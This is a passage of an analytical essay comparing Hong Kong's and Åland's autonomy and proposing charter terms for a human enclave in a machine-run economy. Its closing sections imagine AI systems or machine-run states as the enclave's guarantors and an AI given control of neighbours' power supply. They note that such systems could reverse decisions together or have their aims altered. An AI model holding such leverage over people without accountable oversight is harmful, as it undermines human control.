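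The more immediate strain is over land. Finland wants the power to take over property on Åland that a hostile country might use, while the islanders had spent years negotiating a new autonomy act. *Loppet kört* (Jakobsson, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 Finland's minister for Åland affairs told Katrin Sjögren, the head of the islands' government, that there would be no full reform. Åland missed out on stronger protection for Swedish, among other things, according to *Det här gick Åland miste om* (Smeds, 2026). One Åland politician, Harry Jansson, mainly blamed the nationalist Finns Party. Finland still wanted a shorter, urgent security bill, but Sjögren could not accept all of it, according to *Lantrådet* (Jakobsson, 2026).

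The two governments then bargained. Under the bill that Finland announced in November, its defence ministry could authorise seizing property on security grounds, but only if Åland's government consented each time, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026). Åland would gain the right to require Swedish from people who want to do business there. Jansson warned that Åland would refuse if anyone made the bill even slightly worse (Smeds, *Harry Jansson*, 2026). By 27 November the bill was before Finland's parliament, and Sjögren was defending it as necessary for the islanders' safety (Nya Åland, *Åland får nytt skydd mot nationella säkerhetshot*). It still needs the approval of Åland's parliament.

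Beijing also gave security as its reason in 2020, but it didn't need to offer Hong Kong anything in return. Åland's veto didn't get the islanders the reform they wanted, because Finland can refuse changes too. A rule that requires both sides to agree to changes protects the existing terms, even outdated ones.

### Why the outcomes differ

| | Hong Kong | Åland |
|---|---|---|
| Economic weight | Output fell from 18% to 2% of the mainland's | Always tiny, with about 0.5% of Finland's people today |
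| Outside guarantor | Britain, with no means of enforcement | The League until 1946, and no successor |
| Consent to amendment | Not needed | Two-thirds of votes in its parliament |
| End date | 2047 | None |
| What the central government feared | Separatism, foreign influence and a challenge to its rule | Losing the islands to Sweden, and more recently Russian activity |

Hong Kong's loss of political freedom only loosely tracked its loss of economic weight. In 2003, when the government dropped its security bill, the city still produced about a tenth as much as the mainland. By 2010 the figure was below 4%, but Beijing didn't impose a security law itself until 2020, after the protests and the opposition's election victory. The city's smaller share probably made a crackdown easier, since any damage to business would matter less to China. Beijing also took care to preserve Hong Kong as a financial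 centre where money moves freely, which it still found useful. A human enclave, an area that people govern within a machine-run economy, might likewise lose its elections but keep whatever its neighbours find useful.

Having an outside guarantor doesn't explain the difference well either. Britain has protested repeatedly over Hong Kong, whereas the League that guaranteed Åland's autonomy no longer exists. The League also guaranteed the autonomy of Memel, a Baltic port under Lithuanian rule, but Germany still seized it in 1939. Outside support may have helped in South Tyrol, a German-speaking part of Italy. Austria took its complaint about Italy to the UN in 1960, and the region later won much wider autonomy. Austria was a neighbouring state with a lasting interest in the people it spoke for, as Sweden is for Åland.

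The right to refuse amendments matches the outcomes much better. Beijing used exactly the powers that Åland's law denies to Helsinki. But a veto works only if the stronger side's officials and judges treat it as binding, and Congress did not treat the three-quarters clauses in its treaties that way. The stronger side can also force the weaker side to consent. In 1952 the UN joined Eritrea to Ethiopia as a self-governing unit. Ten years later Ethiopia pressed the Eritrean assembly into ending the arrangement, and the UN did nothing.

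Beijing acted 27 years before its promise was due to end in 2047, so the end date can't have been the immediate cause, but it could still have weakened the promise early on. Suppose keeping its word is worth 1 a year to a government, in trade and reputation, and breaking it is worth 30 once. With 50 years left, keeping the promise is worth 50. After 20 years, keeping it is worth only 30, and from then on breaking it is worth more. With no end date, that point might never come. But President Xi Jinping said in 2022 that there was no reason to change Hong Kong's system and that it must last for a long time, so Beijing may not see 2047 as a deadline.

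Fear explains the timing best. Beijing's pressure on Hong Kong rose sharply after 2019, and Finland began asking for new powers over land on Åland as its fear of Russia grew. For most of the past century, Åland had given Helsinki little to worry about. But being harmless doesn't guarantee that a territory will be left alone. Macau, a former Portuguese colony near Hong Kong, got a similar fifty-year promise, passed its own security law in 2009 and never had protests on the scale of Hong Kong's, yet officials still barred 21 candidates from its 2021 election.

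Finland is also a democracy with independent courts, while China is a one-party state. That alone could account for most of the difference. Åland had a veto, no end date, a less anxious central government and a democratic state around it, and Hong Kong had none of these advantages. Two cases can't show which advantage mattered most, or whether any one would have been enough alone.

Åland's survival shows that a small population can keep its self-rule for a century without any economic power. But Åland never had any to lose, so it can't show what happens when a strong partner becomes weak. Finland has also given up very little to keep its promise. Those who decide whether to keep it are humans who live under the same courts as the islanders and would risk their own rights by ignoring the law.

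### Terms for a human enclave

An enclave's charter should have no end date and should require the enclave's consent to any amendment. It should also say who interprets it, because Beijing got most of what it wanted in Hong Kong without amending the main text of the Basic Law. Finland and Åland settle some disputes through a joint body, the Åland Delegation. Each side elects two members, and Finland's president appoints the chair in agreement with the speaker of Åland's parliament. The body can meet only if everyone attends, so either side could block it by staying away. An enclave would need a rule that keeps the existing terms in force until a dispute is resolved.

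Security exceptions need particular care. Finland's president can still annul an Åland law that affects the security of the state, but only after hearing from the supreme court. In a machine-run economy, almost anything could count as a security matter, including a power line or a chip shortage. The November bill offers a better model, requiring the stronger side to get consent for each seizure.

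Åland's finances are also worth copying, with one change. Finland pays the islands 0.47% of state revenue, excluding income and company taxes and new loans, and returns the income and company taxes it collects there. If state revenue grew a thousandfold, a percentage payment would grow with it, while a fixed sum would become trivial. But a machine-run state would probably get most of its money by taxing machine companies outside the enclave. Åland's formula excludes those taxes, so an enclave's percentage would have to cover all revenue. Finnish law already requires an adjustment when changes in the state's revenues affect the payment.

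Åland's demilitarisation suggests that an enclave would be safer if none of its neighbours could use it against the others. It might ban weapons and large data centres, and let all its neighbours inspect it. In Hong Kong, Beijing punished the opposition for trying to use real power over a government. An enclave that could cut off something its neighbours needed would have more influence over them, but it would also give them a reason to take it over. People might therefore do better to exercise that kind of power through institutions elsewhere, and keep the enclave of little interest to its neighbours.

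### Who could guarantee it

If every strong party is a machine, or a government that depends on machines, the guarantor will have to be one or more of them. The 1921 convention had several guarantors, each of which preferred an unfortified Åland to one armed by a rival. Competing machine-run states or companies might protect a human enclave for the same reason, but only while they remained rivals. They could instead agree to divide it, as Poland's neighbours did in the eighteenth century to avoid fighting over the country.

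Having several guarantors also reduces the risk of losing them all. A guarantor with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 39% chance of collapsing within 50 years. If there are three and they fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in that time is about 6%. But guarantors can fail together, as when one war destroyed the League and most of the order around it. AI systems that ran on the same model or relied on the same chip factories could also fail together, or reverse their decisions together. The charter should name successors, which nobody did for the League, and let the enclave complain to its guarantors directly instead of through the government it is complaining about.

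A guarantor may also have aims of its own. The 1940 agreement gave the Soviet Union a consulate on Åland to check that Finland kept soldiers out, and Russia still has it. According to The Northern Voices, Russian state television asked in a 2024 report from the islands why Finns dreamed of militarising them. Russia has also warned that a change in Åland's status could lead to war, which the Lowy Institute describes as an attempt to divide Finns. Finland's foreign ministry has found no legally certain way to end the consulate's role. An enclave should be able to dismiss a guarantor, as long as others remain.

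Guarantors would need a reason to act as well as the strength to do so. Each neighbour could deposit chips or money with its rivals and lose the deposit if it broke the charter. The rivals would then gain by reporting a violation, but also by inventing one, so an independent body would have to judge the claim.

People could also train an AI system specifically to protect the enclave and give it control of something the enclave's neighbours need, such as part of their power supply. Grant's government hoped to profit from the land, but the system would not have to. People would, however, have to trust its values and its ability to resist stronger systems. If a company could alter the system's aims with a software update, the enclave would depend on that company. Any update should therefore need the enclave's consent, just as any amendment to Åland's autonomy needs the consent of the islands'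 parliament.
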